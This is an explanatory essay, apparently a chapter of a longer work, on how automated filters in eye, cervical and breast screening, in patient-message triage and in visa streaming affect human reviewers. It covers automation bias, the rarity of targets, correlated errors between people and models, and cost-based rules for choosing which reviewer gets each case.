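Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. England screened just over a million people for it in 2020–21, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence for using software.

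Staff photograph the back of each eye, and a primary grader looks at every set. If the photographs are clear and show no disease, the primary grader's decision can be final. A secondary grader reviews any set with signs of retinopathy, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. The most advanced cases and the unreadable photographs go straight to a referral outcome grader, who is an ophthalmologist or a senior grader.

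PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015), a post by the programme's national grading lead, explains that software automatically sends at least 10% of normal results to second-level graders. American smear laboratories also recheck a tenth. In the eye programme, local grading leads must investigate any rechecked case where the first grader missed disease that needed a referral. Unlike a nurse practitioner who chooses which charts to submit, a grader can't keep doubtful cases out of the sample, because the software selects it.

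About a third of people with diabetes in the UK had some retinopathy in 2017, so roughly 660 of every 1,000 people screened might get a normal result. A second grader would look at about 66 of those, and the other 600 or so would rely on the primary grader alone.

The retinopathy screening programme invites everyone back, so a missed case can be caught later. People with no disease or only mild changes return after a year, or after two years once they have had two such results in a row. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so overlooking an early sign has often done little harm by the next appointment, whereas a patient with a blood clot can't wait a year. If a grader misses the same disease twice, the longer interval gives it an extra year to progress. Rescreening also depends on attendance, and nearly a third of the people invited in 2020–21 did not attend.

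England puts more effort than the United States into testing its readers. Under Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening*, regular graders should complete at least ten monthly test sets a year, each with 20 sets of photographs. That makes at least 200 sets of photographs a year, compared with ten in the United States. A reader who was wrong one time in five would have almost no chance of scoring 90% over 200. The guidance covers consultants who grade regularly as well as technicians. NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* also provides recovery test sets for graders whose results raise a red flag.

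But graders know when they are taking these tests. Public Health England warns that the results measure how well someone grades under test conditions, not their "live" grading. A grader may concentrate on 20 test images and still miss something late in a long afternoon, which is one reason to re-grade real cases as well.

According to *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015), new graders must pass online exams before they work unsupervised, and until then a qualified grader must regrade all their images. Graders with no other clinical job need to grade at least 1,000 sets of photographs a year to keep their skills up. There is no national maximum, although managers should check that fast graders are not making more mistakes. An English grader could therefore have a workload that an American regulator would forbid in a smear laboratory, though a set of photographs and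 a slide are not really comparable.

Taylor and Widdowson also tell programmes never to assume that anyone can work without continuous monitoring, "whatever their prior experience or knowledge". That is a better principle than the American exemption for pathologists, and it applies equally to software that performed well in a trial.

### Scotland's automated grader

In Scotland, software has done the first sort for more than a decade. A program called iGradingM checks each set of photographs, and if the images are clear and show no retinopathy, routine grading ends without a human looking at them. All other sets go to a human grader, and then to up to two more levels of human graders if the disease may be serious.

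Scotland's screening programme gives its automated grader the same test as its human graders. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*, a short account of the programme, describes a twice-yearly exercise in which graders get up to 100 images over about a month and have to meet set standards. The programme also checks the automated grader's results continuously.

Giving a program and a person the same test is useful because it allows a direct comparison, but the program probably needs a harder one. If one of fifty graders has trouble with a certain kind of bleeding, only that grader's patients are at risk, whereas a program with the same weakness will make the same mistake on every such patient in Scotland. An exercise with 100 images may not include a single example of that bleeding.

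In the UK National Screening Committee's review, the iGradingM software was less sensitive than human graders at detecting any retinopathy. This is less serious than it sounds, because "any retinopathy" includes mild changes that lead to another screening appointment rather than treatment, and people the software clears will normally come back for screening anyway. Missing disease that already threatens a patient's sight matters much more, but the comparison with human graders did not measure such misses.

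Scotland is working on a replacement. Researchers trained a newer kind of model on images and grades from the national programme, and tested it on 744 images that the programme had used for quality assurance. The model recognised healthy eyes better than human graders did, so it would save more work by leaving them fewer healthy eyes to check.

### Whether England should follow

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises all four UK governments, does not currently recommend automated grading. It first considered the question in 2021 and found the evidence too weak. In 2024 it received a proposal to replace England's primary graders with software. The software would clear the normal cases and send the others to a secondary grader, along with a random 10% of the cases it had cleared. The committee consulted on the new evidence until 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial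 intelligence*, 2026) and does not appear to have changed its recommendation since.

The most relevant study in the UK National Screening Committee's review tested eight commercial systems on 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. Only EyeArt, EyeCheckup and a system from NEC were as sensitive as human graders for disease that needs a referral. These three also performed consistently across age and ethnic groups. The other five did worse than human graders, so approving "AI grading" in general would be a mistake. A screening service has to know which product and version it is buying, because vendors update the algorithms.

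The three good systems were worse than human graders at recognising people who had no disease requiring referral. They would therefore send more of these people to the secondary graders, and nobody knows how the graders would react. The graders might start to assume that most of what the software flags is harmless.

The reviewers also noted that the study's "correct" answers were biased in favour of the primary graders. The likely reason is the same selective labelling that makes a filter look better in a clinic's own records. For most normal results, the primary grader's decision is the only one on file, so if the grader missed a case that the software caught, the study would have counted it as a false alarm by the software.

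No study has compared the whole proposed pathway, in which software grades first and human graders follow, with the current one. The reviewers recommend trying it in real clinics and suggest re-grading a larger share of the software's normal results, at least for a time, to make sure that it is not missing sight-threatening disease. They would also accept a more cautious arrangement, in which the software filters cases before they reach the primary graders.

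These two arrangements would differ in who checks the software. If it replaces the primary graders, secondary graders will re-grade the sample of normal results. If it filters cases before the primary graders see them, the primary graders will re-grade the sample, although they are the first and usually the least senior human tier. The filter arrangement is more cautious with flagged cases because it keeps an extra human tier for them, but its check on cleared cases is weaker. Secondary graders could re-grade the sample in this arrangement too, which would solve the problem with little extra effort.

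Taylor and Widdowson mention that England's approved pathway for human graders no longer includes a simple sort into "disease" and "no disease". The proposal would reintroduce that step using software.

### Smears that nobody reads

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap as a first screen for Pap smears. The machine scans smears and ranks them by how likely they are to be abnormal. It can mark up to 25% of slides as normal, and technologists read the others, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. The machine later became known as FocalPoint, and it labels the slides it clears "no further review".

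The approval rested on a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The trade paper reports that AutoPap was more accurate overall than usual practice, with fewer missed abnormalities and fewer false alarms. That is impressive when up to a quarter of the slides get no human reading, but the result covers the machine and the technologists together. A laboratory could improve overall because its technologists did better on the slides they still read, even if the machine cleared a few abnormal slides that a person would have caught. The short report gives no separate miss rate for the cleared slides.

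The rule about re-reading 10% of negatives does not clearly cover slides cleared by a device, because it applies to cases that a person has read as negative. For automated devices, the regulation mostly requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. CMS has its inspectors ask how a laboratory ensures that it archives the correct slides when a device removes some from the workload. This check would reveal a misfiled slide, but not an abnormal one that the device had wrongly cleared.

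A British trial called MAVARIC, published by Henry Kitchener and colleagues in 2011, tested the technology more thoroughly. It compared ordinary and automation-assisted reading in about 73,000 smear samples, using FocalPoint and a rival system. Both systems direct the reader to the most suspicious-looking parts of the slide. The reader examines those parts and goes over the whole slide only if something seems wrong.

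Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading, so it found about 92 serious lesions for every 100 that ordinary reading found. It raised readers' productivity by 60–80%, but it was not clearly good value once the cost of the equipment was included. The researchers advised against introducing it.

The "no further review" label did much better. If the programme had used it only for routine screening samples, it would have missed less than 1% of the serious lesions. Most of the lost sensitivity therefore presumably came from slides that people read only where the software told them to look, and the slides that nobody read probably contributed little. A designer who worries only about cases that get no human review could overlook this, because a partly read case looks fully reviewed in the records.

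The British trial also casts doubt on one of the American rules. CMS lets technologists exceed 100 slides a day with devices that show them only part of each slide, if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. They then read more slides with a method that was less sensitive in that trial.

MAVARIC's results for cleared slides may not carry over to a population with more disease. England now tests for human papillomavirus first, and technologists read smears only from women who carry it. Lesions are much more common among these women, so more of the cleared slides would contain missed lesions.

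### Fewer radiologists for low-risk mammograms

The best evidence on using software to determine how much human attention a case gets comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

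The interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the full results. This is about what the design should produce. If a tenth of the women score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...", reported how many interval cancers followed each screening method. Doctors diagnose these cancers between one screening and the next. Readers overlooked some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterward.

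| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening in the software group detected 338 of 420 cancers, with no more false alarms than screening by two radiologists. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that screening with the software does not miss many more cancers than screening by two radiologists, and weaker evidence that it misses fewer.

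The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the sensitivity without helping the patient.

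Still, no other filter described so far has evidence this good. The researchers assigned women at random, followed both groups long enough for missed cancers to appear, and counted those cancers. They did not have to rely on radiologists re-reading a sample, because a growing tumour eventually becomes apparent. A clinic could similarly check which patients went to an emergency department in the week after the filter marked their message as routine.

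However, the trial does not support sending low-risk cases to less-qualified people. One radiologist read each low-scoring mammogram instead of two, but that radiologist had the same kind of qualification as the usual pair. If the software gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible tumour, a radiologist still looked at it and could order more tests. The invented clinic's medical assistants may lack both the training and the authority to do the same.

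A clinic would match MASAI more closely if one physician read every message and a second physician read the riskiest tenth. Few clinics would want that, since it would save their physicians no time. MASAI did not test anything like giving low-scoring scans to a trainee, so a hospital could not justify that practice by citing the trial.

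## Can less-qualified reviewers catch what the filter missed?

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every low-scoring mammogram. At the invented clinic, medical assistants read the 7,860 messages that the filter does not escalate, 20 of which are serious. If the assistants caught 30% of the serious messages, they would recognise 6 and send routine replies to the other 14. Physicians who caught 80% would miss only 4.

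Both rates are invented, and 80% may be too generous. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system, had marked anything suspicious. The four recognised 87.8% of the cancers overall, but when the first reader had missed a cancer, they caught it only 20 times out of 52, or 38%. The first reader had already marked most of the cancers counted in the 87.8%, so a hospital relying on that figure would greatly overestimate how often its second readers catch what the first reader missed. If the clinic's physicians also caught 38%, they would miss about 12 of the 20 messages.

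The radiologists had an easier task in one respect, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer, whereas misses are rare in a real queue. Those misses also carry a reassuring label, and some are hard to recognise for the same reasons the filter missed them.

### Rare cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

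Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 normal ones, all under fictitious names, into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

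All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were not especially hard to see. Someone who rarely finds anything tends to stop searching sooner and to dismiss ambiguous signs. The two readings differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was, since the later one was obviously a study. But radiologists should be more careful when they think a mammogram is from a real patient, so the setting probably does not explain the extra misses in the clinic.

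A filter makes serious cases rarer among those it does not escalate. In the clinic, about one in 12 escalated messages is serious, compared with one in 393 of the unescalated messages the assistants read.

Rarity does not always matter this much. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices were no more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, perhaps because the task was relatively easy. A message about crushing chest pain is probably easy to recognise even if such messages are rare, but the message about the sore calf is not. All of these experiments used images. An assistant who reads a three-line message to the end cannot stop searching early in quite the same way, but can still dismiss an ambiguous sentence.

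Judging by the mammography study, a clinic that tests its assistants on 20 messages, half of them serious, will probably overestimate how many serious ones they would catch on an ordinary afternoon. Slipping a few invented messages into the normal queue would give a more realistic figure. Evans and colleagues suggested something similar for radiologists.

Adding enough invented messages to make serious ones seem common is less attractive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tried this with fake targets in a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the real targets, but in one experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. If the clinic's assistants sent up 20% of the harmless messages, physicians would get about 1,570 messages on top of the 2,140 they already read.

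### The "routine" label

A reviewer who receives a message knows that the filter has judged it routine, and may trust that judgement too much. The American College of Physicians raised this concern, known as automation bias, in Utah.

The best-known comparison of novices and experts is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced got 45.5%.

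*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, notes that the AI system in this experiment was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A system that is wrong 12 times in 40 also gives its users many chances to become suspicious. The clinic's assistants would get far fewer, because the filter's "routine" label is wrong only once in 393 times.

More recent experiments mostly support the view that training helps. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of invented patients, with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents who read a falsely low estimate had to recognise the danger from the text alone, which is close to the assistants' task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces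 the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath, with and without predictions from an AI model. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers.

| Study | What it compares | Less experience or training | More experience or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
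| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct management of malignant cases, with correct and with wrong estimates | 92% → 48% | 88% → 96% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy without AI and with wrong predictions | Down 18 points (nurse practitioners and physician assistants) | Down 10 points (physicians) |
| *The impact of AI feedback* | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | Down 9.6% (students) | Down 4.3% (radiographers) |

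The less experienced group lost more in every study, but some of these comparisons are weak. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had only ten residents in each group, and the physicians who reviewed the invented cases also decided the correct answers. Jabbour and colleagues did not design their study to compare professions, and did not test whether the difference between them was statistically significant. None of the studies included medical assistants, who have much less training than nurse practitioners or radiology residents.

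Some experiments also tested the wrong kind of error, because they used false alarms and someone reviewing cases the filter did not escalate has to resist false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, for example, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable.

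That can happen to experts too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI, then at the same ones six weeks later with prompts from a commercial AI system. For 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also paused slightly fewer times on these images. At those rates, a reader would catch about 14 of the clinic's 20 misses without the filter's label and about 8 with it.

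That was a small pilot with an unusually large share of AI errors, and every reader saw the unaided images first. The result is still consistent with the 38% that Sossavi and colleagues' radiologists achieved, which makes 80% look optimistic even for physicians. AI can also help people with less specialised training. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after the eye-tracking paper, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. But those benefits depend on the AI detecting the cancer, and any serious case in the non-escalated pile is one the filter missed.

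Teaching people about AI does not fully protect them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, who scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest after adjustment. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether it helped.

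Hiding the filter's score from assistants may not achieve much, because they would still know which queue they are working on. Jabbour and colleagues tried something similar. For some clinicians, the AI model withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them. The clinicians had to confirm that they understood this did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Even so, they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when no AI was involved and 41% when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. They still saw other predictions about the same patient, which may have drawn their attention away.

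Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer seems more promising. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with those in the other studies, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. At the clinic, assistants could read a mixed queue of messages from both sides of the threshold and learn the filter's decision only after recording their own. They would also see serious messages more often, but they would have more work.

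### Do people and filters fail on the same cases?

Suppose a clinician and an AI model each assess the same 1,000 cases. The model is wrong on 75 and the clinician on 95. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about seven cases, and the clinician would get about 90% of the model's 75 errors right. If they were both wrong on 15, the clinician would get only 60 of the 75 right, or 80%, even though the clinician's overall accuracy is the same.

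These figures come from a worked example by Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. They want hospitals to measure such overlap on their own cases before adopting a model, by recording each clinician's unaided decision, running the model on the same information, and comparing both with the correct answer. This would take many cases, because at these error rates a clinician and model whose errors were unrelated would pass the proposed test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits. As far as they knew in October 2026, no hospital had published such a comparison.

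Evidence from other settings suggests that people and models share some errors, but far from all. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems got the leading diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. Sending those eight to a physician would have achieved almost nothing, though eight cases are very few, and a case that all five systems get wrong is probably hard.

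Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models on breast cancers that a pair of radiologists had missed at an earlier screening. The models found 83.0% and 79.8% of them, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the cancers the radiologists had detected. The cancers that people missed were somewhat harder for the models too, but the models still found most of them. People may not do as well at catching what a model misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had found, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that people missed. Because the study selected cases where the AI and the readers disagreed, it shows how their errors differ but not how often both miss the same cancer.

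The differences can be larger outside medicine. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and reasoning questions and best on questions about images, while the order was reversed for AI models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four AI models could recognise fake images offered as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34.

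A second model may share the filter's blind spots, which is a good reason to prefer a person as the receiving reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing the most accurate model for both stages could therefore leave more shared blind spots than a designer expects. A model can also copy a person's mistake. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first.

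Patient messages may be worse than images in this respect, because the filter and the assistant have only the same few lines of text. The calf message opens with a request for a work note, so both may mistake it for a paperwork request.

The study of 3.6 million message threads by Mitchell Tang and colleagues suggests that small features of style, besides greetings and length, could mislead both the filter and the reviewers. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or a positive tone were more likely to reach the clinician the patient had addressed, and messages containing "please" were less likely to, according to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026). Reading level made no difference. Writing style accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with only a high school education and those with a college degree, and for 43% of the gap between patients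 on Medicaid and those with commercial insurance, Columbia Mailman School of Public Health reports.

Patients received a reply in 77.5% of threads, but the study did not check whether the replies were adequate. It also left non-English messages out of the analysis of style. If a filter learned from these decisions, it would tend to give low scores to short, polite messages without a greeting. The staff who received those messages would also be inclined to close them, so the same patients could be disadvantaged at both stages.

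### Training for one narrow task

People without a medical degree can do as well as doctors when the task is narrow and they practise it constantly. In England's breast screening programme, specially trained radiographers read mammograms alongside radiologists. Yan Chen and colleagues compared the two professions in a 2023 *Radiology* study of more than a million mammograms and found no clear difference in how many cancers each detected.

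But these radiographers are a poor precedent for the medical assistants. They have postgraduate training in reading mammograms and must read thousands a year. They also answer the same question about every mammogram, whether the woman needs further tests, while a message could be about a rash, a refill or a stroke. A clinic could get closer to the radiographers' situation by training some assistants to handle only one kind of message, such as requests for work notes, and to recognise the dangerous symptoms that tend to appear in those messages.

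### The death of William Mead

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died in December 2014 of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after a long chest infection. His mother had called NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical advice. A call adviser without clinical training went through the questions in NHS Pathways, the computer system that sorts callers. Like an automated filter, the system helps decide who speaks to a clinician, though it uses scripted questions rather than a classifier.

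A receiving reviewer has the best chance of catching what a filter missed when they have information the filter did not use. The NHS 111 adviser who took the call about William Mead could hear him crying in the background, which the script did not take into account, but did not know what the crying meant. NHS England's investigators concluded that a medic would probably have recognised William's "cries as a child in distress" and realised that he needed urgent care, according to the BBC's *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*.

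Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that call advisers "are trained not to deviate from the script", National Health Executive reported. He said the investigators wanted advisers to learn when to ask more questions, how to spot a complicated case, and when to bring in a clinician sooner. Keeping to the script is reasonable for most calls, because an adviser without clinical training who ignores it could easily do harm. But when the script is wrong, the only person on the line has no clear way to act on a suspicion.

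The script itself was not sensitive enough to warning signs of sepsis such as a sudden drop in temperature, according to Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions*. Putting a doctor on the final call would have improved William's chances, but GPs, who are fully qualified doctors, had already missed his illness.

NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) promised changes to the tool and the staffing. Callers who answered yes to one new question would get urgent primary care within two hours. NHS England also accepted that it had to rebalance the numbers of clinical and non-clinical staff.

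### Red, amber and green visa applications

The UK Home Office, which handled about 2.9 million applications to enter the country in 2015–16, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, but officials still made the decisions. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, the UK's independent borders and immigration inspectorate (ICIBI) examined how the ratings affected those decisions.

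The inspectors were confident that staff did not refuse red applications automatically. Officials had assessed those applications individually, tested the evidence where necessary, and were comfortable recommending a visa, according to EIN, an immigration law news service. But the inspectors qualified this by pointing to the officials' "daily expectation" levels and to grant rates of nearly 100%, which can hardly have been for high-risk applications.

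A grant rate near 100% is ambiguous in the same way as a high negative predictive value. It could mean that officials checked carefully and almost every green applicant deserved a visa, or that officials approved green applications without reading them. An official with a daily decision target and a label that is nearly always right has little reason to look for exceptions.

Critics of the tool worried mainly about the opposite error, that it unfairly discriminated against particular applicants. They objected to how the ratings influenced decisions, not to junior staff handling the green-rated applications, so the case is weak evidence about reviewers' qualifications. ICIBI's later report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, called on the Home Office to demystify the tool. EIN reports that the department suspended it in 2020 after legal action by two campaign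 groups and replaced it with an "interim workflow routing solution".

### What makes re-escalation work

An assistant who suspects that the sore calf is dangerous still has to get the message to a nurse or physician. The rules that bar assistants from making clinical judgements allow this, but many assistants won't do it if they need a manager's approval or have to depart from a script. They need explicit authority to escalate any message, including one that the filter scored 0.01, and "I'm not sure" has to be an acceptable reason.

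The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. If closing a message takes one click and re-escalating it means filling in a form, the clinic's assistants will catch fewer of the filter's mistakes. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, so a clinic that praises its filter to new staff may make them worse at catching the filter's mistakes.

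Reviewers also need enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. A quota like the visa officials' adds a different pressure, because stopping to think about a message makes it harder for an assistant to reach the day's total. A clinic could leave re-escalated messages out of the quota, or give assistants extra credit for them.

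Training should probably focus on recognising danger rather than on the limits of AI. The residents who resisted the wrong cancer estimates had all completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, while the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still followed flawed advice. This conclusion is tentative because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Familiarity with AI may help somewhat. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments when the model deferred to them, while the others missed 13 points more. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

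The clinic must also accept many needless re-escalations. Suppose the assistants catch half of the 20 misses but also send up 5% of the 7,840 harmless messages. Physicians would then get 402 extra messages, about 40 for every serious one, compared with about 12 for every serious one among the messages the filter escalates. Some physicians will complain, and an assistant who hears "why did you send me this?" several times a week will soon stop sending anything doubtful. Assistants rarely find out what happened to the patients whose messages they closed, so those complaints may be the only feedback they get. The clinic could at least tell them whenever a message they sent up turned out to be serious.

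## Which cases should go to which reviewers when skill and cost differ?

The invented clinic's filter gives physicians the messages most likely to be serious. Some of those are so obviously serious that an assistant would have recognised them too, while some lower-scoring messages need a physician's knowledge. If physicians can read only a limited number of messages a day, they should get the ones where their review would improve most on an assistant's.

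Machine learning researchers call this problem "learning to defer". A system learns from past cases when to decide for itself and when to hand a case to a particular expert, either a person or another model. Most of this research dates from 2018 or later.

### The cheapest reviewer, counting mistakes

The basic rule is to choose, for each case, the expert with the lowest sum of consultation fee and expected loss from that expert's errors, as Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out. For a patient's message, this sum is

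expected cost = review cost + *p* × (1 − catch rate) × cost of a miss

where *p* is the probability that the message is serious. The catch rate here is the chance that this reviewer would recognise this kind of message as serious if it is. A physician is therefore worth the extra money when

*p* × (physician's catch rate − assistant's catch rate) × cost of a miss > extra cost of the physician

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 and a physician's review costs 5 more than an assistant's. Case A is a message about chest pain. In case B, a patient asks for more back-pain tablets and mentions some numbness, which is occasionally a sign of a compressed nerve that needs urgent surgery.

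| | Case A (obvious) | Case B (subtle) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is serious | 10% | 2% |
| Assistant's catch rate | 95% | 20% |
| Physician's catch rate | 98% | 80% |
| Expected loss with an assistant | 5 | 16 |
| Expected loss with a physician | 2 | 4 |
| What a physician saves | 3 | 12 |

Case A should go to the assistant, because the physician would save 3 but cost an extra 5. Case B should go to the physician, who would save 12 for the same extra cost, even though A is five times as likely to be serious.

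A filter that sorts by risk would do the opposite. If the physician has time for only one of the two messages, sorting by risk gives an expected loss of 18, with 2 from case A and 16 from case B. Swapping the two cases would halve the expected loss to 9, with 5 from case A and 4 from case B, and take no more of the physician's time.

The rule also covers leaving a message unread, which is equivalent to assigning it to a reviewer who costs nothing and catches nothing. If an assistant's review costs 1 and catches half of the serious messages, it is worth the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. The average non-escalated message in the clinic has a *p* of about 0.25%, so it is just worth an assistant's time. A physician who caught 80% would save only about 0.76 more on that message, far less than 5. At these costs, it isn't worth having physicians read every non-escalated message, but it is worth looking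 for the ones that resemble case B.

The example leaves out re-escalation, which makes assistants a little more expensive. If they send physicians the serious messages they recognise and 5% of the harmless ones, about 14% of messages like A will still reach a physician. At 6 per physician review, this adds 0.84 per message to the assistant's cost. Sending A straight to the physician would then be worth 3.84, still less than 5.

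### When the numbers are wrong

All the numbers in the example are invented, and a real clinic would have only rough guesses. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, to alter the decision.

| | A goes to the physician if it is | B goes to the assistant if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the case is serious | Above 16.7% | Below 0.83% |
| Gap between the two catch rates | Above 5 points | Below 25 points |
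| Cost of a miss | Above 1,667 | Below 417 |
| Extra cost of the physician | Below 3 | Above 12 |

The probability is the most worrying entry because it comes from the filter. If the filter gives case B a probability of 0.5% instead of 2%, the physician appears to save only 3, so the message goes to an assistant. The rule can send a subtle message to a physician if the filter gives it a modest score, but not if the filter wrongly gives it a very low one.

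Physicians may also be worse at case B than the example assumes, since the radiologists caught only 38% of the cancers that a first reader had missed. If physicians caught 38% of serious messages like B and assistants caught 20%, a physician would save only 3.6, and B should go to the assistant. That would be the cheapest choice, but most of these messages would still go unrecognised.

For case A, the decision changes if assistants catch 92% instead of 95%. A clinic would have to test each tier on roughly 640 serious messages to show that the gap between the tiers is 3 points and not 5. For case B, where the gap is much larger, 20 messages per tier would probably be enough. Small gaps also matter less, because even if assistants catch only 92%, leaving A with them costs the clinic just 1 more per message than sending it to a physician.

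The cost of a miss is partly a moral judgement, and managers may not want to put a number on it, but their routing implies one. If the other figures are right, a clinic that leaves case B with assistants is acting as if a miss costs less than 417.

If a miss costs 2,000, the physician saves 6 on case A and 24 on case B, so both should go to the physician. If the physician has time for only one, B still comes first. Raising the cost of a miss changes how many messages should go to a physician but not their order, as long as the cost is the same for every message. But if a missed heart attack costs more than four times as much as a missed nerve compression, A comes first.

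### Where the idea came from

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, ranked cases by how much one decision-maker would improve on another. They argued that an algorithm should help to choose which cases to automate, and that the best candidates are those where the doctors' expected error exceeds the algorithm's by the most. Researchers at the time mostly asked whether an algorithm was better than doctors on average.

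In a test on retinal photographs from people with diabetes, individual doctors made the wrong referral decision on about 5.5% of the images, and an algorithm working alone did so on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. The algorithm was better on average, but a doctor was less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images. Automating the rest also freed doctors' time, so several doctors could look at the same difficult image.

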